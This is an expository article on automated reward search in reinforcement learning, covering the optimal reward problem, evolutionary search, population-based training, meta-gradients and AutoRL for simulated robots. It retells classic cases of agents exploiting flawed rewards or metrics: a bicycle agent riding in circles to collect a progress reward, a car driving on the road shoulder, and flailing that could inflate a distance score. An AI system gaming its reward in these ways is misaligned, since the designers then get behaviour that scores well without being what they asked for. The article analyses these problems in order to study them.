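# Automated reward search in reinforcement learning: evolution, population-based training and meta-gradients

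## The task metric, the training reward and the two loops of a reward search

Automated reward search is a group of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. A human designer normally writes that feedback, called the reward, and revises it when the program learns badly. In a reward search, a second program takes over this revision. It tries different rewards, trains a learner on each, and keeps those whose learners do best on a score the designer fixed beforehand. Researchers have built such searches with evolutionary algorithms, populations of learners that train in parallel, derivatives taken through the learning process, and, since 2023, language models that write the reward as code. All of these methods use the fixed score to choose rewards, so they can replace a reward that teaches the wrong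 thing but cannot detect that the score itself is wrong.

### A humanoid that has to travel

One example is *Humanoid*, a simulated two-legged robot from Gymnasium, a widely used library of test problems. The learner, or agent, controls the robot's 17 joints. Every 0.015 seconds of simulated time, it receives 348 numbers that describe the body's position, its motion and the forces on it (the state), and responds with 17 torques (the action). The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. An episode is one attempt at the task. In *Humanoid*, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds, and ends early if the robot's torso sinks below one metre.

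After every step the agent receives a reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible. Most algorithms also apply a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) ran a reward search on this same humanoid and set γ to 0.99 for one of its two learning algorithms. With that γ, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 percent of its value, and a reward at the end of a full episode keeps about 0.004 percent.

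If a designer wants a robot to walk and measures success by the distance it covers in an episode, distance is the task metric, the fixed score by which the designer judges a trained agent. Some papers call this score fitness, objective, extrinsic reward or benchmark score. The training reward is the step-by-step signal from which the agent learns, and it can be quite different from the task metric. By default, Gymnasium's humanoid receives 5 for each step it stays upright, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second, minus penalties for large torques and hard contacts.

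Before penalties, an agent that stands still for the whole 15 seconds receives a total reward of 5,000. An agent that runs at three metres per second and falls after 300 steps covers 13.5 metres but receives only 2,625. The default reward therefore ranks the motionless agent higher, even though the runner does better on the distance metric.

### Why designers add to the metric

The simplest remedy would be to train on distance directly. If the agent receives its distance only when the episode ends, the reward is sparse, meaning zero at almost every step, and the agent has little information about which of several hundred actions helped. The designer can instead reward the distance gained at each step, but this signal is still crude. An untrained humanoid falls over almost at once, and a forward lunge may well gain more ground than a first clumsy attempt at balance, so learning can settle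 on the lunge. Faust and colleagues point out that an agent has to explore until it happens to improve the metric, which can take prohibitively long, and that many ways of improving it are undesirable. For example, the humanoid might run while flailing its arms, or roll along the ground.

Their results on a related task, in which the humanoid must get up from the floor, show how much information a pass-or-fail metric loses. Standing means raising the body to about 1.4 metres, and few agents managed it. Across 1,000 training runs, the final heights clustered instead around 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75 metres, where the agents had probably learned to sit up or rise onto one knee. A metric that records only whether the agent stood scores all of these as failures. This makes it harder for the agent to learn, and harder for anyone to choose between rewards by comparing the agents they produce.

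Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which guide learning before the agent has achieved the task. They usually start with a simple term such as distance, train a policy and watch what it does. Then they add a term for energy use or an upright torso, adjust the weights and train again. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard arrangement as training on R + F but evaluating on R alone, where R is the original task reward and F is the shaping reward. Some methods instead replace R with a new signal during training.

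Wiewiora (2011) calls shaping "powerful but precarious". The standard cautionary example, which Bahrpeyma retells, is an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward on each lap without ever reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a shaping reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it has the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and the potential Φ is a fixed function that gives each state a number. With this form, the discounted shaping rewards over a whole run cancel to the same total whatever the agent does. The guarantee does not cover how quickly an agent finds an optimal policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics work has relied on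 simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee.

### The search, step by step

Tuning a reward by hand is a slow search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) records a joking name for it, "graduate student descent". Automated search repeats the same four steps.

1. Propose a candidate reward. For the humanoid this could be a new set of weights on the upright, speed, torque and contact terms.
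2. Train an agent on that candidate with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure the task metric. The trained agent runs a number of episodes (50 in the experiments of Faust and colleagues) and the search averages the distances. The candidate reward plays no part in this step.
4. Revise. The scores so far guide the choice of the next candidates, and the cycle starts again until the budget runs out.

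The process that carries out steps 1, 3 and 4 is the outer loop. In symbols, let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the training reward, here the four weights, and let Θ be the set of all values the search may try. R_θ(s, a) is the reward that the parameters θ assign to action a in state s. A policy is π, and τ is one episode played with it, a sequence of states s_t and actions a_t up to a last step T. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over such episodes. The inner loop looks for the policy with the highest expected return under the training reward:

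$$\pi_\theta \;\approx\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The outer loop looks for the parameters whose trained agent does best on the task metric. Write G(τ) for the metric's value on one episode, in this case the metres covered, and J(π) for its average:

$$\theta^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\; J(\pi_\theta),\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[G(\tau)\right]$$

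The task metric G does not contain the reward parameters θ. They affect G only through the trained agent, so evaluating a candidate reward generally requires training an agent on it, which is why reward search takes so much compute.

The first line uses an "approximately equal" sign because real training stops when the budget runs out and returns whatever policy the algorithm has reached by then. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* accounts for this in the definition, which uses a learning procedure where the first formula has an exact maximum. If training always found the best possible policy, a designer who could use the metric as a reward would have no need to search, since no other reward could beat it. A different reward can do better because agents are limited, which is the central observation of the optimal reward problem, the first formal statement of the subject.

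Theoretical work often assumes that the agent fully maximizes the training reward. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent optimizes the original reward plus an adjustable term, and the upper level tunes that term so that the resulting optimal policy does well on the original reward alone. Even then, several policies can be optimal under the training reward but score differently on the task metric, so the formulation may need a rule for choosing among them.

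The metric can also come from a different setting than the one in which the agent trains. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies in one set of environments and chooses the shaping reward by a validation score, to find rewards that produce agents able to handle unfamiliar conditions. For the humanoid, that would mean training on flat ground and scoring on slopes.

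### Three ways to run the outer loop

Evolutionary searches follow the four steps most literally. Each candidate reward gets a complete training run and is judged only by the final agent's score. The method requires no knowledge of how the agent learns, and the reward can be anything a computer can evaluate, including a program with no adjustable numbers in it. But a full run for every candidate takes a lot of computation. Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents for each search, 100 at a time, so a search took about ten times as long as ordinary training and used up to a thousand times the computation. With one of their algorithms, each agent trained for two million steps of 0.015 seconds, so 1,000 agents amount to nearly a year of simulated movement. Language-model methods mostly keep this structure but use a language model to propose the rewards. They can use far fewer candidates.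 In the experiments that produced the new search methods of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a search at full budget took 40 training runs.

Much of that computation goes on relearning the same things. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, call methods of this type Darwinian, because every new agent starts from random weights and whatever its predecessors learned is lost. They call population-based training (PBT) Lamarckian, because agents inherit what earlier agents learned. In PBT, a group of agents trains in parallel, each with its own settings. From time to time the method compares one agent with another picked at random, and the weaker one copies the stronger one's network weights and settings, with some noise added to the settings. When the settings include the training reward, the reward changes in the middle of a run, as it did for the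 agents that learned to play capture the flag in a 3D video game. A population of forty takes about as much computation as forty training runs, however many times the rewards change, but the forty have to run more or less together. Bai and colleagues also note that comparing agents mid-run can discard "late bloomers". A reward that builds good balance first and speed later would be especially likely to be discarded this way.

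Meta-gradient methods don't need a population. A learning update is a calculation that takes in the training reward and produces a slightly changed policy. If every part of that calculation is differentiable, the chain rule gives the direction in which to shift θ so that the next update will raise the task metric more. The method can follow this derivative, called the meta-gradient, while the agent trains, so a search takes about one training run. Each update requires more computation, because differentiating through a step that already uses a gradient requires second derivatives. Bai and colleagues count the overhead of such higher-order gradients among the reasons to prefer evolution. The derivative also covers only the updates it passes through, often a handful out of many thousands. From evolution to PBT to meta-gradients, the number of training runs falls from hundreds to dozens to roughly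 one, and each reward is judged at an earlier stage of learning.

### Learnability and fidelity

In a reward search, the agent may do badly on the metric, or it may do well on a metric that misses what the designer wanted. A single score is not enough to tell which has happened. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a tension between rewards that are easy to optimize but poorly aligned with the designer's intent and rewards that are well aligned but too hard to learn from, such as a signal given only when a robot has finished its job. Learnability is how readily an agent can learn from a given reward within its budget. Fidelity is how closely the behaviour that scores well matches what the designer wanted.

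The outer loop is meant to address learnability, but it also detects one kind of infidelity, where the training reward favours behaviour that scores poorly on the task metric. One of Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rewards produced circling. A search that scored each candidate by whether the bicycle arrived would have rejected that reward. Similarly, if a humanoid reward gives so much for standing that the robot never moves, that reward will score zero metres and rank below almost any other candidate.

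The search has no such check for a fault in the metric. A metre counts the same however the robot covers it. Gymnasium prevents rolling by ending the episode when the torso drops, so part of the designer's intention is built into the simulator instead of the score. This rule does not prevent flailing. The default training reward includes a penalty for large torques, but it is at most about 0.27 a step, when all 17 joints push at their limit, and an extra 0.22 metres per second of forward speed offsets it. If flailing makes the robot faster, a search judged on distance will favour lowering the torque penalty further, and the result will register as an improvement.

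Making a task metric easier to learn from can also make it less faithful to the designer's goal. For the task of getting up from the floor, Faust and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with the height the robot reached, so that the search could distinguish promising candidates from hopeless ones. This change also gives partial credit for kneeling. More episodes or more candidates will measure the height more precisely, but somebody has to look at the robot and judge whether being on one knee is halfway to what the designer asked for.

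## 1991 to 2011: why the best training reward can differ from the task metric

Animals learn from signals such as hunger, pain and the taste of food, while their evolutionary success depends on how many descendants they leave. The first computer searches for rewards grew out of attempts to understand this difference between the learning signal and the measure of success. By 2011, this work had produced a general definition of the best training reward and identified several limits on agents that allow training on such a reward to give better results than training on the task metric itself.

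### Creatures that inherit their rewards

The earliest of these simulations date from 1991. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a population of creatures on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. According to Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, each creature had two neural networks. An evaluation network, which the creature inherited and kept unchanged for life, scored how good its current state was. An action network chose the creature's moves. Reinforcement learning adjusted the action network's weights, using the change in the evaluation from one step to the next as the reward. Creatures that stored enough energy reproduced, with mutations, so evaluation networks that led to useful habits spread.

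Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long a population lasted before it died out. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The genes for "being near food is good" at first stayed much the same across the population, presumably because creatures needed them to learn to approach food. Later, creatures were born with the tendency to approach food, and those genes began to vary.

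The simulation had no task metric set by a designer. Survival and reproduction alone decided which of the creatures' rewards persisted. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) similarly argued that an animal's motivation system must evolve together with the behaviours it evaluates.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, added an explicit score and gave the search a general definition, which became known as the optimal reward problem. It starts with an agent *A*, which has a learning algorithm and settings but no reward, and a set 𝓡 of candidate rewards. The agent's environment *E* is drawn from a probability distribution *P*. A fitness function *G* assigns a number to every possible history *h*, the record of what the agent observed and did over its lifetime. *G* represents reproductive success in the evolutionary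 setting and the task metric in engineering.

To evaluate a candidate *r*, draw an environment from *P*, let the agent live and learn there with *r* as its training reward, and score the history. The value of *r* is the average score over many such lives, and the optimal reward *r*\* is the candidate with the highest value:

$$V(r)=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\left[G(h)\right],\qquad r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}V(r)$$

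The symbol ⟨A(r), E⟩ stands for the interaction between the agent and the environment, which can vary from run to run because both may involve chance.

A search for a reward to train a humanoid usually scores the finished policy. In the optimal reward problem, the score covers the agent's whole lifetime, including early learning, when it performs poorly. A reward that teaches decent behavior quickly can therefore score higher than one that teaches better behavior late. The reward also has to work across environments drawn at random, so it can encode only what they have in common, and the agent must learn the rest.

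*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller account by Singh, Lewis and colleagues from 2010, requires the set of candidates to include a fitness-based reward, which gives the agent the metric as directly as possible. Its total over a lifetime equals the fitness. If fitness is the number of children, for example, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. It is the natural baseline because a designer who trained on the metric alone would use it.

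### Why a hungry agent needs a reward for water

One of the 2009 experiments takes place on a grid of 36 cells, divided into four rooms with gaps in the walls. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one life to the next. Eating removes the agent's hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, its thirst has a 10 percent chance of returning at each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, over a life of 75,000 steps. Drinking does not directly increase fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty.

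The agent uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action *a* in each state *s*. The number estimates the discounted reward that will follow. After each step the agent moves its estimate towards the reward *r* it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\right]$$

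The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ is 0.99. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it acts at random with a small probability ε.

Each candidate reward assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of them. They gave every candidate the best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse grid, so that a reward would not lose merely because the settings suited another one. The best reward had these values:

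| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, quenching thirst raises the reward by 0.04 a step, although the fitness function ignores thirst. The agent therefore gets a signal as soon as it drinks. Under a fitness-based reward, the benefit of drinking appears only after the agent has walked back to the food and eaten, and value updates must then propagate that benefit back to the water.

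Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized the agent for being thirsty while hungry, and performance peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards with larger incentives kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too rarely and its fitness suffered. The outer loop therefore found a useful intermediate goal and limited its weight in the reward. A designer who guessed that water matters would still have had no obvious way to guess the right penalty.

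The small negative rewards also encourage exploration. The table starts with values close to zero, so an action that leads to a slightly negative reward soon looks worse than an untried one, and the agent switches. A simple fitness-based reward, positive after a meal and zero otherwise, cannot produce this effect, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why it did very poorly.

Some numbers in the best reward are harder to explain. It gives a fed agent more reward when it is thirsty than when it is not, which looks backwards. But the agent cannot eat while thirsty, so it is both fed and thirsty only when thirst returns just as it eats. The value may have little effect on behaviour, and not every entry in a searched reward should be read as a deliberate preference.

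### Play that pays off later

In a companion experiment, the food was prey inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the prey escaped. In one version, each life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing the agent did in that first half could raise its fitness. The best of the 54,000 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 in other situations, so the agent spent its early life opening boxes. Once food appeared, it ate at a nearly constant rate, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward first had to learn that boxes contained food.

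Singh and colleagues compare this to play. Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated when an animal does it for a particular outcome, such as food, and intrinsically motivated when the animal does it for its own sake. Monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles without a prize, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat. One older theory held that animals learn to enjoy such activities by associating them with food or comfort. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that association. Evolution probably made exploring and playing rewarding in themselves because they helped ancestors survive and reproduce.

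On this account, there is no sharp line between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation. Eating and play are both means to having descendants, though eating is the more direct one. Each becomes rewarding to the extent that seeking it helps a learner do better over its life.

The experiments are modest evidence about animals. Singh and colleagues chose which features a reward could depend on, including box status. They also set the rate at which boxes close so that an agent would do better by running between the two than by waiting at one. The results show that a search for fitness can produce a reward for play in a suitable world, but they don't show that animal play arose this way. They are stronger evidence about reward design, because they show by example that the most direct translation of a metric into a reward can train an agent poorly.

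### Short lives, poor models and shallow plans

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) attributes the gain to the agent being bounded, meaning that something about its construction or circumstances stops it from doing as well as possible on the metric. A different training reward can partly make up for that limit, and the best reward depends on what the limit is. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), developed this argument and moved it from evolution to engineering, replacing fitness with a designer's preferences.

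A short lifespan is one such limit. In Sorg's fish-or-bait experiment, a grid has worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm scores 0.04 and eating a fish scores 1. To catch a fish, the agent must pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it. The agent learns to eat worms easily but needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg ran a separate reward search for each lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

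The best rewards produced worm-eaters in lives of up to 25,000 steps and fishers in lives of 26,000 steps or more. Agents that learned from the metric did not benefit from fishing until their lives lasted about 40,000 steps, even though Sorg had added the best constant he could find to each of their rewards. In longer lives, the searched reward kept an advantage of about 450 points.

For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and strongly penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. An agent could learn to fish in that time but would not live long enough to make up for the time spent learning, so the reward kept it away from fish. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the signs switched, and the best reward punished eating worms so that the agent would not be distracted on its way to the fish. In both cases, the agent did better by the designer's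 score than one that shared the designer's preferences.

A poor model of the world is another limit. In a foraging experiment, a worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The agent can see a worm only when standing on it. It learns a model of what each action leads to and plans with no depth limit, but the model uses only the current observation, so it keeps no record of which corridors the agent has just searched. When the metric was the reward, the agent tended to get stuck returning to a place where it had once found food.

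Sorg and colleagues let the search combine the reward for eating with a reward for novelty, equal to 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The novelty reward is 0 for an immediate repeat and 0.9 after ten steps. The best mixture put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and only 0.147 on eating. The reported averages, over runs of 200,000 steps, amount to these totals:

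| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the metric | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Keeping track of searched corridors | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The new reward made the agent sweep the corridors even though its model still predicted food in the wrong places. By doing so, the agent achieved about 65 percent of what the agent with a proper memory did.

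A potential-based shaping reward could not have done this, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and the policy that this agent computed from the metric and its faulty model caused the problem. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for agents like the Q-learner, such a reward is equivalent to different starting values in the table. Later learning gradually overwrites those values, but the forager needed a lasting change in what it sought.

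### Why an unlimited agent needs no separate reward

Sorg and colleagues also ran the foraging task with the worm in plain view and varied how many moves ahead the agent could plan. At a depth of zero, the agent did not plan, so it acted at random whatever its reward. At small depths, the worm was often beyond the agent's planning horizon, so every move looked equally good, and a reward for novelty led the agent to search systematically. At some depths, this agent matched or beat one that planned two moves further but used only the metric as its reward. From a depth of eight, the agent could find a path to the worm from anywhere on the grid, and no other reward improved on the metric.

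An unlimited agent cannot score higher on the metric by training on a different reward. To see why, let a policy depend on the agent's whole history so far, and let J again be its average score on the metric. An unlimited agent that receives the metric as its reward follows a policy π\* with the highest J of all possible policies. If it receives another reward *r* instead, it follows some policy π_r. Since π_r is also one of the possible policies, J(π_r) can at most equal J(π\*).

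To count as unlimited in this argument, an agent must pursue the metric exactly as the designer adds it up, without a discount factor of its own, and must handle its ignorance of the environment as well as possible. A Q-learner that would eventually find the best policy is still limited, because the metric counts the steps it spends learning. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels reached a similar conclusion about people in 2006. A creature that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants, while one with less understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex.

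So the task metric is the right reward for an agent without limits, which no designer can build. A separate reward can help a limited agent, but it contributes less as the agent becomes more capable on a given task, and may even become a handicap. For example, a forager that gained a proper memory but kept its strong reward for novelty would have a reason to wander when it could go straight to the worm.

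### What an exact search guarantees

The fishing agent's reward ranks fish below worms, and the forager's reward is mostly about novelty. Read as statements of what the designer wants, both are badly wrong. The case for using them anyway rests on a simple guarantee. Let r_G be the training reward that passes the metric on unchanged. If r_G is one of the candidates and the search finds the true maximum, then

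$$V(r^{*})=\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}V(r)\;\ge\;V(r_G)$$

because the largest value in a set is at least as large as any other value in it. The agent with the chosen reward will therefore score at least as well on the metric, on average, as the same agent trained on the metric directly. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, state this for every agent and environment, and add that the two values are equal when the agent is unlimited. The inequality says nothing about how similar *r*\* and r_G look, so it holds even when they rank outcomes in opposite orders. It does depend on several conditions.

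**The metric is among the candidates.** Sorg ensured this in every experiment. Without r_G in the set, even the best candidate might score below r_G. Including the metric is not always possible, because a designer may care about something the agent cannot observe, and then no reward computed from the agent's observations can reproduce the metric.

**The guarantee assumes an exact search.** Singh and colleagues tried every combination on a grid of values, but the best reward could lie between the grid points, and they describe the rewards they found as good, not optimal. The guarantee can still hold for a rough search if the designer tests r_G along with the other candidates and keeps it unless another one does better.

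In practice, the search estimates each reward's true average, V(r), from a limited number of lives. When it compares thousands of candidates, the winner's measured score is probably partly due to luck, and its true value could be lower than that of r_G. Scoring both again on fresh lives is a sensible check. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the differences in the 2009 experiments, which were significant at a level of one in 100,000.

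**The guarantee holds only while the agent, the environments and the lifespan stay the same.** The best fish-or-bait reward for a life of 25,000 steps produces an agent that keeps eating worms, and by step 26,000 an agent with the next reward in the series has overtaken it. A designer who tests agents over short lives but deploys them for long ones would choose the wrong reward. Even when conditions stay the same, the guarantee concerns an average, so the chosen reward may do worse than the metric in some of the environments.

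Some rewards do carry over. Sorg built a grid with a dark room in which the agent could not tell two cells apart, and found a reward that penalized visits to places where the agent's model predicted badly. He then used it in another grid, where a fan blew the agent off course. The agent averaged 0.0782 worms per step with this reward, compared with 0.0806 with a reward tuned to that grid and 0.0335 with the task metric as the reward. This is encouraging, but the two grids were similar and the agent was the same in both.

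**V(r) leaves out the computation used to find *r*.** Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation when a better reward exists, and strong mitigation when searching for it is a better use of a fixed computing budget than, for example, planning more deeply on the metric. Their agents divided their computing time between choosing rewards and choosing actions, and outperformed agents that used all of it to choose actions in small grid worlds and the board game Othello. The exhaustive searches of 2009 took far too much computation for that comparison. Search methods that needed less soon followed, including genetic programming, which Niekum and others used in 2010, and the gradient method of Sorg, Singh and Lewis in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*.

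Even when all of these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the score on *G*. If *G* does not correctly measure what the designer wanted, a higher V(r) can come from better behaviour or from behaviour that the metric overrates, and the inequality holds in both cases. An agent's limits may have hidden this problem. For example, a humanoid that learns from distance alone might never discover that flailing makes it faster, but a reward that helps it learn could also help it discover this.

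Sorg assumes that designers know their preferences, but acknowledges in the thesis that they often do not fully understand them. The thesis gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer rewards it for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then finds it driving on the shoulder of the road because nothing in the reward discouraged that. Sorg sets aside the separate problem of finding out what the designer really wants, which is called preference elicitation. Bratman and colleagues likewise take the designer's objective as given. If the car's designer used arrivals and crashes as the task metric, a reward search would have no basis for rejecting a reward that led the car to drive on the shoulder.

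## From 2010: evolving reward programs and reward weights

The reward for the hungry and thirsty agent of 2009 had only four entries, few enough for an exhaustive search. If the reward also depends on which of the 36 cells the agent occupies, it has 144 entries. Even with two possible values per entry, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ candidates. Later searches therefore used the scores of earlier candidates to decide which ones to test next. The first evolved small reward programs, and others adjusted the weights on reward terms that engineers had already written.

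### Rewards as programs

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which breeds computer programs through repeated selection and random change. The system, PushGP, evolves programs in a language called Push. According to *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019), Push keeps a separate stack of values for each type of data. An instruction takes its inputs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there. The following list, made up for illustration, computes a reward from two inputs that are 1 when the agent is thirsty or hungry and 0 otherwise:

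`(thirsty −0.04 × hungry −0.01 × +)`

The computer multiplies the thirst input by −0.04 and the hunger input by −0.01, then adds the results. An agent that is both hungry and thirsty receives −0.05, and one that is only hungry receives −0.01. The exhaustive search had found the same two values for a hungry agent.

Every nested list of instructions and numbers is a valid Push program, so a randomly changed program still runs. A mutation might turn −0.04 into −0.06, or replace "thirsty" with the agent's horizontal position. Crossover puts a piece of one program into another. Higher-scoring programs are more likely to pass on their parts to the next generation.

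Most genetic programming systems assess a program by running it (Spector, 2017). A reward program takes longer to assess because an agent must first learn from it. Niekum used the same fitness measure as the 2009 experiment.

With hunger and thirst as the only inputs, the best evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search, because evolution could choose values between the grid points. Adding the agent's two coordinates as inputs produced a slightly better reward. The search with coordinates lagged behind the one without them until about the tenth generation, then overtook it. Niekum also added two or four irrelevant inputs, random whole numbers from 0 to 4, and they slowed progress relatively little. This suggests that a designer can give the search more inputs than it needs and rely on selection to identify the useful ones, at least in a world this small.

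The fuller study, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010), suggested that a reward search might be particularly useful when the agent may face any of several environments, when the environment may change, or when the agent's life may be short. W. Langdon, who catalogued the study for a bibliography of genetic programming, judged the gain slight but statistically significant in an unchanging environment, and larger when the environment changed or the agent's life was short.

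In *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, Gulčíková (2025) evolved shaping rewards for CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The outer loop scored each reward on the agent's final performance, how smoothly it learned and how well it resisted forgetting. In some cases, agents with evolved rewards learned up to 15 times faster than agents with the original sparse reward. Randomly generated shaping rewards also helped somewhat, so part of the gain came from having any extra signal. Evolved rewards outperformed random ones mainly with one of the two learning algorithms she tested.

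### AutoRL: weights instead of programs

Robotics engineers usually know which quantities a reward should contain, but not how much each should count. AutoRL, a method from Google, searches only for those weights. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, introduced it for a wheeled robot that senses obstacles with a laser scanner. The training reward is a weighted sum of terms r₁ to r_n:

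$$R_\theta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\,r_i(s,a)$$

The reward for driving to a nearby goal had six terms, covering elapsed steps, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and arrival. The task metric measured only whether the robot came within a set distance of the goal. The reward for following a path had four terms, and the metric was the share of waypoints reached.

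AutoRL follows the usual four steps of a reward search, starting with random reward weights. An optimizer then uses the scores of all finished agents to choose the next set of weights. Chiang and colleagues trained 1,000 agents this way, up to 100 at a time, and kept the weights whose agent scored highest.

A second search then kept the newly found reward fixed and varied the sizes of the neural networks. It scored each network by its return under that reward instead of by the task metric. Any difference between the reward and the task metric could therefore influence the choice of network.

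In *Long-Range Robotic Navigation via Automated Reinforcement Learning*, Faust and Francis (2019) estimated that 1,000 agents gathered five billion steps of experience, or 32 years of driving. Each agent took about 12 hours to train.

In the training environment, the searched agent scored 0.90 at reaching goals, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned agent. For path following, the scores were 0.56 and 0.26. The advantage was smaller in three larger buildings that the agents had not seen. There, the searched agent succeeded in 98.7 percent of path-following attempts, compared with 88.3 percent for the hand-tuned agent, and in 89 percent of attempts to reach goals, compared with 86.5 percent.

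The hand-tuned agents also twirled and alternated between driving forwards and backwards, although their sensor could not detect obstacles behind them. The searched agents drove smoothly forwards. The path-following metric did not measure smoothness, and the training reward for that task had no term for turning. Smooth driving probably scored well because it helped the robot reach waypoints, so here the metric favoured a style that a designer would also have wanted.

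In the path-following search, AutoRL tuned both the weights and the distance at which a waypoint counted as reached. The task metric used that same distance, so the metric was not fixed, and a larger distance could raise the score without any change in the driving. Chiang and colleagues regarded this as a way to give credit for what the particular robot could manage. The search selected 0.371 metres, a modest distance for a robot 0.3 metres wide, but part of the difference between 0.56 and 0.26 may come from easier waypoints.

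### How AutoRL chooses the next weights

The navigation study used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. CMA-ES draws sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, moves the centre towards the best sets and adapts the spread. A year later, Faust and colleagues applied AutoRL to simulated walking robots and chose the weights with Gaussian process bandits instead.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score of untried weights from the scores of similar ones. It also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. After *n* trials, let μ_n(θ) be the predicted score of weights θ and σ_n(θ) the uncertainty. The standard rule tries the weights with the best optimistic estimate:

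$$\theta_{n+1}=\arg\max_{\theta}\left[\mu_n(\theta)+\sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(\theta)\right]$$

The number β_n sets how much uncertainty adds to each estimate. Suppose one set of weights has a predicted distance of 100 metres with an uncertainty of 5, and another has 90 metres with an uncertainty of 30. With β_n equal to 1, the optimistic estimates are 105 and 120, so the search tries the second set. That set may perform badly, but the result will improve later predictions.

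This method is closer to Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to choose which resource-intensive experiment to run next, than to evolution, although Faust and colleagues call it evolutionary and refer to its agents as a population. The procedure selects the best agent, but no candidate has parents, and the weights neither mutate nor recombine. Because the model pools information from all the trials, a single lucky score among poor neighbours has less influence on where to search next than it would in an evolutionary method.

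### Results on four simulated robots

The 2019 study covered four tasks. In three of them, a four-legged Ant, a two-legged Walker and a Humanoid were scored on the distance they traveled. In the fourth, a Humanoid getting up from the floor was scored on height. The rewards had terms for achievement (speed or height) and survival, and penalties for effort and, except for the Walker, impacts. AutoRL changed only the weights of these terms. The searches were as large as those for navigation, and each agent was tested over 50 episodes.

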